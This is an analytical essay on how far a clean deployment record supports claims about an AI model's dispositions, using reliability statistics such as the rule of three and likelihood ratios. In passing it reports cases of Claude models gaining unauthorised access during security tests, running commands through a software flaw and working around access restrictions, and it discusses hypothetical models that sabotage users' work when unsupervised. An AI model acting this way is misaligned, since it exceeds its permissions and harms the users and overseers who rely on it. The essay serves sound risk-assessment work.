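# What Incident-Free Deployment Shows About an AI Model's Dispositions

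## The inference from a clean record to a disposition

A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, may handle many millions of conversations in the months after its release. If nobody records any serious misbehaviour, people may naturally conclude that the model has no tendency towards it, as they do with lifts, aircraft engines and employees. This argument infers what the model is like from what happened, so its strength depends partly on statistics and partly on what sort of property a tendency is.

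Developers now use a version of this argument in their risk reports, which assess the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 cites the clean record of earlier and similar Claude models as one reason to expect the new model to behave well. Anthropic makes the same inference in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the stronger model Claude Mythos Preview, and in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). In the Opus 4.6 report, the company also cites tests of the new model and says that no single part of the argument is enough.

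Arguments of this kind belong in what engineers call a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. It has four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the safety case persuades them otherwise. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases, but AI developers are newer to them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration in September 2026, and by November the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes it had introduced.

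In a safety case, a clean record is evidence that someone still has to connect to the objective, which is harder than it looks. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that the probability of an event killing a thousand or more people stay below one in ten million per year. A few years without such an event are far too few to establish a probability that low. The record can support the objective, if at all, only through a more general claim about how the model behaves.

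### What a disposition is

That general claim is about a disposition, which is what a model would do if certain conditions arose, whether or not they have arisen. AI researchers often call this a "propensity."

In philosophy's standard example, a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour ever seems necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M (the manifestation) when C (the stimulus condition) if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For a language model, C might be "the model has administrator rights on a server and nobody is watching its commands", and M might be "it switches off the logging". Since language models usually choose their words with some randomness, a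 realistic version replaces "would" with a probability, which is how often M would follow if C occurred many times.

Suppose ten thousand glasses stand in a warehouse for a year and none breaks. Those ten thousand glass-years without a breakage are no evidence about how the glasses respond to a blow, because nothing hit them.

Philosophers have found problems even with the simple conditional, and two of their counterexamples have a practical counterpart here. In one, someone wraps a fragile glass in packing material. The glass does not break when struck, yet many would still call it fragile because the packing only masks the disposition. Others reply that the wrapped glass is merely disposed to break when struck without its packing. This disagreement hardly matters for reading a safety record, because on either view it is sensible to include the packing in the condition. For a language model,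 the packing consists of restricted permissions, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and human reviewers. A record built up under these safeguards reflects both the model and the safeguards. Anthropic makes the corresponding division in its method, where harm occurs only if the model attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. A history without harm may therefore include attempts that failed.

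The other counterexample runs the opposite way, with breakage but no disposition to break. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound it makes when struck and tears it apart. Some AI incidents are a little like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The break-ins alone do not show whether such a model would also attack a system it believed was real.

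### Incidents, exposure and opportunity

An incident is an occurrence of the specific misbehaviour that a claim is about, and a record is incident-free when it contains none. The same history can be free of one misbehaviour and contain many instances of another. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes took misaligned actions to get through difficult tasks, but also says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company judged these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. So whether Claude's record is clean depends on whether the claim concerns unauthorised commands or something like a sustained plot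 against its developer. The misbehaviour also has to be defined before incidents are counted, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can nearly always find one that never occurred.

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, in a stated unit such as conversations or agent-hours (hours in which a model works through a chain of actions by itself). An opportunity is one occasion on which the misbehaviour was possible and had either a trigger or a purpose. If the unit is conversations, a conversation about a soup recipe adds one to the exposure but no opportunity to plant a flaw in a company's software. In the warehouse, the exposure was ten thousand glass-years and there were no opportunities. Use inside a developer's own offices provides more opportunities. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company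 was assessing, although it had no permission to manage access controls.

A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations it meets, such as how much of its use is homework, how much is medical questions, and how much is unsupervised work on a server. The term comes from software reliability engineering, where engineers need it because a program's failure rate always depends on how the program is used. The same program fails more often for a customer whose work uses the faulty part.

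### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who cites a clean record may mean that incidents were rare in past use, that they will be rare in future use of the same kind, or that the model would behave well under conditions that were rare in past use. It is easy to move from one claim to another without noticing, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

A hypothetical model has held ten million conversations in a year, with no recorded attempt to sabotage a user's work. The most modest claim is about past use, that the model attempted no sabotage in those conversations. If someone had examined every conversation and could recognise sabotage without fail, this claim would need no statistics. In practice, people and automated monitors check only some of the conversations and can miss sabotage in those they check, so even this claim requires an estimate of how much went undetected.

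A forecast about future use has to treat the ten million conversations as a sample from which to estimate an underlying rate of incidents. This estimate is reliable only if the conversations are independent enough that luck, or some circumstance common to all of them, does not explain the absence of incidents. The rate also has to persist. If the developer retrains the model, gives it access to email or sells it to a new sort of customer, the forecast concerns a different model or a different use from the one sampled.

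The claim about unfamiliar conditions is the one that really concerns a disposition, and a little arithmetic shows why it asks for so much more. Let $\pi(s)$ be the share of use that falls into situation $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that the model misbehaves in that situation. The overall rate of incidents is then

$$r = \sum_s \pi(s)\,q(s).$$

A clean record is evidence that $r$ is small. But $r$ is an average, and it can be small either because the model behaves well everywhere or because the situations in which it behaves badly are rare. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives the model broad access and no supervision, and the model commits sabotage in half of those conversations. Its overall rate of sabotage is one in twenty million, and the chance of no incidents in ten million conversations is about 61%, so a clean record is more likely than not. A customer who then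 uses the model in a job where the same condition arises once a day should expect sabotage about every other day.

Inferring how a model will behave in rare conditions from its everyday use requires a further premise about how general a bad disposition would be. Anthropic's argument is mainly about coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that a model would pursue consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. It argues that a model with such goals would probably have left some sign of them in so much use. This is reasonable, but it has much less force against misbehaviour that appears only in a narrow set of contexts. Anthropic concedes in the Opus 4.6 report that its case against this context-dependent kind is somewhat weaker and depends more on which scenarios it tested, and the August *Risk Report* has separate headings for the two kinds. The inference to rare conditions is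 roughly as good as the premise that a bad disposition would be general, and many more ordinary conversations would do little to strengthen it.

### Five questions about any clean record

How far a particular record supports any of these claims depends on the answers to five questions.

1. How many independent trials does the record contain? If a thousand customers run the same script on the same model, the thousandth run adds very little to the first.

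2. In what unit does the count run? Ten million conversations might include a hundred thousand agent-hours and only forty real opportunities for sabotage. "No incidents in ten million" and "no incidents in forty" would then describe the same year.

3. What share of failures would anyone have noticed? Anthropic first looked for break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and when Anthropic went through these it found a fourth break-in, which dated from January 2026. Until then the months before its discovery had looked cleaner than they were. And these were the company's own tests, which it could search again whenever it liked.

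4. Did the system and its use stay the same? By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview is both more capable than any earlier Claude model and used with more autonomy. A year of chat with a weaker predecessor is then a sample from a different process.

5. Did the conditions of concern occur? For sabotage these would be something like wide access to important systems together with weak supervision. If they never came up, the record has the same defect as the warehouse, however good the answers to the other questions are.

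The claim about past use depends on the unit of use being counted and on what people would have noticed. A forecast also assumes independence and constancy. Only the claim about unfamiliar conditions, which matters most for catastrophic harm, requires all five assumptions.

### Confidence and prior belief

Even a record that does well on every question yields a number that is easy to misread. Statisticians usually report it with a confidence level. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one conversation out of a thousand, and that conversations are independent. A run of 3,000 conversations without an incident would then happen about 5% of the time. So an observer who does see 3,000 clean conversations can say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand: if it were that high or higher, a record this clean would turn up at most about one time in twenty. (In general, $n$ clean trials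 put the ceiling at about $3/n$.)

Turning this into a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a thousand also requires a prior, which is a belief about how likely the various possible rates were before looking at the record. Suppose two people look at the same 3,000 clean conversations. One already thought that models trained in this way almost never commit sabotage. The other suspected that the model would commit sabotage, but only when it could not be caught. Both expected a clean record, so seeing one gives neither of them much reason to change their mind, and they still disagree about the model even though they agree on the data.

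Anthropic's reports use the record of older models to help form prior expectations about a new one. The Opus 4.6 report discusses that record under the heading "Prior expectations", and in the Mythos Preview report Anthropic counts it among the evidence behind its "prior estimates" of the risk. The conclusions people draw from one model's use, right or wrong, become part of their starting belief about the next. If they read too much into the old record, they will underestimate the new model's risk before anyone has tested it.

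## The bound that zero failures give

The figure of $3/n$ comes from a short calculation that treats each use of a system as a trial that either succeeds or fails. The probability of failure is the same in every trial, and no trial affects another. The usual illustration is an urn of white and black balls, where someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs before drawing again. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* applies this to computer programs. Each ball stands for one past run, white if the output was correct and black if it was not.

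The calculation's assumptions fit conversations with a language model badly in several ways, but it is still a useful starting point because it is close to the best case for anyone relying on a clean record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the calculation by arguing that although its assumptions are normally wrong, a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is far too optimistic.

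### Deriving the bound

If a trial fails with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which a completely clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms of the left-hand equation gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and since $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.605$, the bound becomes about $4.6/n$. Reaching the same bound at 99% confidence therefore requires about 50% more trials than at 95%.

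Doctors know this as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave it its medical form in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a death can put an upper bound of about 6% on the death rate. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. With fewer, the approximation is a little too high.

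Some systems run continuously and have no obvious trials to count. For these, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, convert the failure probability per input into a failure rate per hour. If a program receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the probability that it runs for $T$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^{KT}$, which is approximately $e^{-KpT}$ for small $p$. Writing $\lambda$ for the hourly failure rate $Kp$ and setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper bound of $\lambda \approx 3/T$. A million hours without a failure therefore give an upper bound of three failures per million hours, whether the program receives ten inputs an hour or ten thousand.

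A record with one failure still bounds the failure rate. If $\mu = np$ is the expected number of failures, the probability of seeing at most one is $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$, by the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. This equals 0.05 when $\mu$ is about 4.74, so the bound after one failure is about $4.7/n$. After two it is about $6.3/n$. After a first failure, it takes about 58% more trials, with no further failures, to get back to the bound that zero failures would have given.

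| Trials | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 21 million |
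| 1 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 220 million | 1 in 210 million |

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is how often the method gives a ceiling at least as high as the true failure rate, not the probability that one particular system's rate is below its ceiling.

To see the difference, suppose someone tosses a coin from their pocket five times and gets five heads. Counting tails as failures, the formula gives $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or about 0.45, so at 95% confidence the probability of tails is below 45%. Hardly anyone would conclude that the coin is 95% likely to be biased towards heads, because nearly all coins are close to fair, and a fair coin gives five heads in a row about once in 32 attempts.

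Specialists make this mistake too. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) is largely about the difficulty of applying these statistics properly, yet it describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question. Kalra and Paddock are more careful in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They explain in a footnote that they speak of confidence rather than probability because, once the data are collected, the true rate either lies inside the calculated range or does not.

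### Rates too low to test

Aviation authorities require that critical systems on airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, just one of an airliner's many critical systems would have about a 10% chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. By the rule of three, showing such a rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one computer continuously.

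Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how much testing more machines at once would help. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of ten billion hours. On average, one machine would need over a million years of testing to produce its first failure, and 10,000 machines side by side would still need 114 years. A test that ends at the first failure also often passes bad systems. When they chose more acceptable error rates for the test, it needed three failures and 342 years.

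Engineers had hoped to avoid this by writing several versions of a program and letting them vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But the versions' independence has to be established, and Butler and Finelli argue that this means showing that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes as much testing as before. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

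Unlike an aircraft computer, a popular language model runs in so many copies at once that a billion hours of use may take months rather than millennia. But these hours accumulate after release, when any failure already harms real people. Littlewood and Strigini similarly say that even a developer whose software had achieved such reliability would not know it until after very extensive use. Many short runs are also a poor substitute for long ones. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that one copy will run for two hours without failing. This matters for a model that people have mostly used for brief chats and now want to leave working alone for days.

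Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system is to complete a further run after one clean run. The answer depends on what the observer believed about the failure rate beforehand, and they chose a belief meant to express ignorance, in which every value of $\lambda$ counts equally. A system with rate $\lambda$ gets through $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Weighting each rate by this probability, and scaling the weights to total 1, gives the updated belief $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability of a further $t$ clean hours is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that belief:

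$$R(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. So after a thousand clean hours, the odds of another thousand are even, and someone who starts from this belief would have to see a billion clean hours before expecting even odds of a billion more.

The result depends on the starting belief, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic, since it makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as likely as one between 0 and 1. Under this belief, the common misreading of confidence does no harm, because the probability that $\lambda$ exceeds $3/t_0$ is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Littlewood and Strigini also tried more favourable beliefs, and found that anyone who concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that a system will probably last a million hours must have more or less thought so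 before the test.

Eighteen years later Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these left doubt about whether the test equipment was realistic and recognised every wrong answer. Meanwhile some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. They also complained that supporters had credited them with fixed numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never proposed. What can be shown depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. They said that if they rewrote the earlier paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident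 anyone can be in a claim.

The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and an annex gives the failure-free operation that would qualify existing software for each. The annex is guidance rather than a requirement. For software that runs continuously, these are the figures as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them:

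| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which must be a slip, since higher confidence cannot require fewer hours. Ladkin's version of the table gives a tenth as many hours at every level, because he requires software to meet only the lenient end of its band. Both versions follow the rule of three. Daniels and Tudor doubt that the annex should be used this way at all, because they think most software does not have a constant probability of failure.

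### A worked case: driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* for RAND, an American research organisation, when developers of driverless cars were citing test mileage as evidence of safety. They asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the probability of getting through one without a death is $R = 1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}$, and the requirement is

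$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so the required distances are only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

Safe cars can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass 5% of the time, as the 95% level intends. But a fleet twice as safe would pass only about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would still have a death within 275 million miles about a quarter of the time.

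Kalra and Paddock therefore treated 275 million miles as a minimum and then considered fleets that do have fatal crashes. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, among others, for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That objection applies to the figures in the billions but not to the 275 million, which comes directly from the formula for independent trials.

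When the study appeared, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

Reaching the mileage does not settle the question about deaths, because the test also requires that nobody died, and Waymo's main comparison combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injury. The evidence for this combined group is very strong. Waymo (2026) counted 94% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles to the end of March. Its data page gives the difference as 47 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about fifty. With three observed crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the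 expected number is about 7.8. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the true reduction is therefore at least about 84% at the same confidence level.

Deaths alone are too rare for anything like this. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, and a single death in the driverless record would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Driverless Future, a website on the industry, pointed out that RAND counted people killed rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people. By its figures, counting fatal crashes instead raises the target by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death that another driver caused would still end a clean record. Waymo's cars also drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026), whereas RAND's benchmark covers every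 road in the country.

Cars with far fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to kill fewer people, because what usually prevents a broken leg also tends to prevent a death. Inferring from a model's low rate of minor misbehaviour that it will not do something catastrophic requires a similar link between what prevents each, and it is much less clear that one exists.

### From a bound to a forecast

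Even a low ceiling on the rate can allow many incidents if future use is heavy. Suppose a model has handled 100 million conversations without an incident, and its developer expects a billion more next year. The ceiling is three incidents per 100 million conversations, so the clean record is compatible with a rate that would produce about 30 incidents next year. In general, $n$ uses without an incident are compatible with a rate that would produce about 30 incidents in the next $10n$ uses.

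Thirty incidents is near the pessimistic end of the range. An observer who started from Littlewood and Strigini's belief that all rates are equally likely would expect about ten incidents and put the chance of none at one in eleven. To be 95% sure of no incidents, that observer would need a record nineteen times as long as the period ahead. A product whose use is growing quickly usually has a record shorter than the period ahead, so the record gives little assurance against a failure that must not happen even once.

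Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the 95% ceiling as the rate in later calculations, as a precaution, can backfire. Suppose one drug has had a single death among 1,000 patients and another has had none among 1,000. A hospital that records the first drug's risk as 1 in 1,000 and applies the rule of three to the second will record the second's as 3 in 1,000, and so prefer the drug with the death. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against mixing observed rates with ceilings, and adds that combining several ceilings makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%. For example, if a harmful act needs two independent safeguards to fail, there is much less than a 5% chance that both ceilings are too low. Winkler and colleagues recommend carrying the whole range of plausible rates through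 the calculation instead.

### Choosing when to count

The bound also assumes that nobody chose the counting period because it was clean.

An observer who starts counting on the day a system is released can announce the result at any moment before the first failure and still be wrong at most about 5% of the time. The announced ceiling of $3/n$ is too low only if $n$ is greater than $3/p$, where $p$ is the true failure rate, and a system lasts that long without failing only about 5% of the time. The same limit holds even if the observer waits for the first failure and then ends the count just before it. Decision Science News simulated counts that stopped halfway to the first defect, and nearly all the ceilings were above the true rate.

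Choosing where to start counting can distort the bound much more. Some factories display the number of days since the last accident and reset it to zero after each one. A developer who counts uses this way and waits for $n$ clean ones in a row will get them eventually, however unreliable the system is. If the true failure rate is exactly $3/n$, each attempt at a clean run of $n$ has a 5% chance of success, so on average there will be 19 failures before one succeeds, over about $6.3n$ uses in all. A report that mentions only the last $n$ uses would put the ceiling on the failure rate at $3/n$ with 95% confidence, although this procedure was certain to produce such a report. The same problem arises when somebody searches a long history for its longest clean stretch, or checks twenty kinds of misbehaviour and reports only the one that never occurred. If all twenty had true rates of $3/n$, about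 one would be clean by luck.

There is sometimes a good reason to restart the count. Daniels and Tudor say that engineers must do so after a failure, because 10,000 hours with ten failures, each repaired, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none. More defects of the same sort probably remain. But their test has a known required length, and the earlier failures stay on record. Similarly, a developer can fairly begin a new count with each model version if it fixes the count's starting point and length in advance and publishes the earlier versions' incidents beside it. Otherwise, each new model could start with a clean record even if the series had an incident every few months.

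## How far a clean record should change belief

Even when a developer fixes the counting period in advance, the zero-failure bound gives only a ceiling on the failure rate. To work out how much more to trust the model, an observer needs at least two hypotheses about it, and the probability of the record under each. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. With the hypothesis of misbehaviour on top, a ratio below 1 is evidence in the model's favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem then gives the new belief:

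$$\text{odds after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}.$$

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sabotages its user's work once in every million uses on average, and a 90% chance that it never does. Someone checks every use and would always recognise sabotage. The probability of a million clean uses is $(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.37, if the model sabotages at that rate, and 1 if it never does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.37, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by it gives a probability of about 4% that the model is a saboteur. After ten million clean uses, the ratio is about 1 in 22,000 and the probability is about 1 in 200,000, which is negligible for most purposes.

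This result depends heavily on the rate of sabotage the observer assumed. Suppose the observer divides the 10% equally between sabotage once in a million uses and sabotage once in a billion. Ten million clean uses all but eliminate the first possibility but barely reduce the second, so the total probability of sabotage falls only to about 5%. Even a billion clean uses would leave it at 2%. A clean record of any length provides no evidence if a misbehaving model would have behaved well throughout anyway, because the likelihood ratio then stays at 1.

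A model that fails at the rule-of-three ceiling, $3/n$, is about 5% as likely to produce $n$ clean uses as a model that never fails (a likelihood ratio of 0.05). Suppose an observer considers only these two possibilities. If they gave the $3/n$ rate a 10% chance beforehand, they should now give it about 0.6%. If they gave it 90%, they should still give it about 31%.

### Comparing two failure rates

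Hardly anyone claims that a model never gives a harmful answer, so the practical comparison is often between a higher and a lower rate of harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through this case for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security vendor. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

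Let $p$ be the worse rate and $p/2$ the better one, since a 50% reduction is, according to Kaur, the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

A clean record on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.001 as it is if the rate is 0.0005. An observer who began at even odds would still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44%.

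The exponent $np/2$ is the difference between the expected numbers of failures under the two hypotheses. Over 520 prompts, the expected number is about a half at the worse rate and about a quarter at the better rate, so a clean result is unsurprising under either. If both rates were ten times lower, the ratio would be 0.97. A clean record of fixed length is therefore weaker evidence when the event is rarer, because such a record is then likely under both hypotheses.

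A single harmful answer in the same test would give a ratio of about 1.54, so at these rates one failure changes belief more than a clean record does. The two results are equally strong evidence when the worse rate predicts about 0.69 failures in the whole test, or 1.33 failures per 1,000 prompts for a test of 520 prompts and 6.93 per million for a test of 100,000. Above that rate, a clean record is stronger evidence. In Kaur's example, the worse rate is 1%, and a clean record over 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

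That example is less striking than it sounds. At a failure rate of 1%, the worse hypothesis predicts about five failures, so seeing only one is evidence for the better hypothesis, as a clean record would be. Kaur notes that a single failure stops counting against the model at twice the crossing rate. With 520 prompts, a clean record therefore outweighs a single failure that does count against the model only when the worse rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

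Kaur also asks how rare a harm can be before a clean test of practical size stops being useful. If "useful" means at least halving the odds of the worse rate, and 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, a clean test of that size can't halve the odds. Wide use has a statistical advantage over a benchmark because the boundary is inversely proportional to the number of trials. A deployment record of 100 million independent, fully observed uses would lower it to about 1.4 in 100 million.

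But halving the odds is a lax standard for a serious harm. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator who starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. This takes 914 clean prompts at a worse rate of 1%, and 92,096 at a rate of one in 10,000. By the same formula, a rate of one in ten million requires about 92 million.

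One clean result on a more searching test can provide as much evidence as many clean results on ordinary prompts. Suppose a test would draw out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were acceptable. A clean result would then be 0.11 times as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. Reaching that ratio with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the dangerous model's failure rate were one in 1,000. But if the test drew out the behaviour 90% of the time from both kinds of model, a clean result would be no evidence at all. Kaur invented these numbers for illustration. Measuring the real rates requires trying the test on a model known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the fault.

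### Believing that the fault is absent

The result of the sabotage example depended heavily on the word "never". As clean uses accumulated, belief moved to the hypothesis that the model would keep behaving well however long anyone used it. Software engineers call such a system fault-free, or "perfect", and have studied what belief in perfection adds to a clean record.

Let $P_0$ be the probability that a system is fault-free, and let $q$ be its probability of failing on each use if it is not. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving $n$ independent uses as

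$$P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as use grows, but the first does not depend on $n$, so the probability of surviving any period without failure cannot fall below it. A low failure rate alone does not guarantee such a minimum. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. If the system fails on one trip in a billion, the fleet has a 5% chance of completing all three billion trips without a failure. Someone who could justify 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault could put that chance at 90% or more.

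The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim is plausible for a program that has only a few lines of code, does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and has been thoroughly checked by engineers. It may also be plausible when a formal proof excludes one particular kind of failure. They consider the chance negligible for a popular word processor. A language model with billions of learned parameters is nothing like the simple program, and nobody has proved that one will not commit sabotage.

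Bertolino and Strigini use "perfect" to mean correct with respect to what users actually require, but nobody has written down the correct response to every possible prompt. "This model is perfect" therefore has no clear meaning, and on any ordinary reading it is false, because language models make mistakes every day. A narrower claim, such as "this model never deliberately sabotages its user's code", makes more sense because it needs only a definition of sabotage instead of a full specification. Anthropic's argument about coherent misaligned goals fits this pattern fairly well, if a model either has such goals or lacks them.

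Even the narrow claim is probably not exactly true of any language model. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and for a harmful fragment this is usually tiny rather than zero, so a model with no inclination to sabotage could still produce a destructive command by chance. Ordinary software has a similar problem, because nobody can be certain that even a well-tested product has no faults. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) suggest replacing a failure rate of zero with one very close to zero. If a "practically perfect" model fails once in a trillion uses on average, its chance of surviving a billion uses is 99.9%, which barely lowers the floor. Over a trillion uses, the chance would be 37%. A model can therefore be called nearly perfect with respect to one defined misbehaviour, as long as its total use stays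 well below the point where even this tiny failure rate makes an incident likely enough to matter.

A developer might cite its earlier products to support the belief. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) models an assessor who wants to know how often a development process produces perfect programs. If the assessor can state only one prior belief, such as a 5% doubt that the process succeeds at least 90% of the time, clean records from earlier products cannot guarantee any reduction in that doubt, because the success rates the assessor considers possible might all lie too close to 90% for the records to distinguish them. If the assessor adds a second belief, about a success rate of 99%, the assessor can learn something from the records. In a simplified case where every imperfect program fails once in 1,000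 uses, ten earlier products with 10,000 clean uses each reduce the 5% doubt to about 2%. Increasing this to a million clean uses each makes almost no further difference, but fifty products with 10,000 each reduce the doubt to about 0.05%.

AI developers are in the less helpful position because they have only a few model generations, which people have used very heavily. A hundred million more conversations with last year's model would help establish whether that model was sound, but the model would still be only one product of the process. The calculation also assumes that the products are similar, and successive models may not be.

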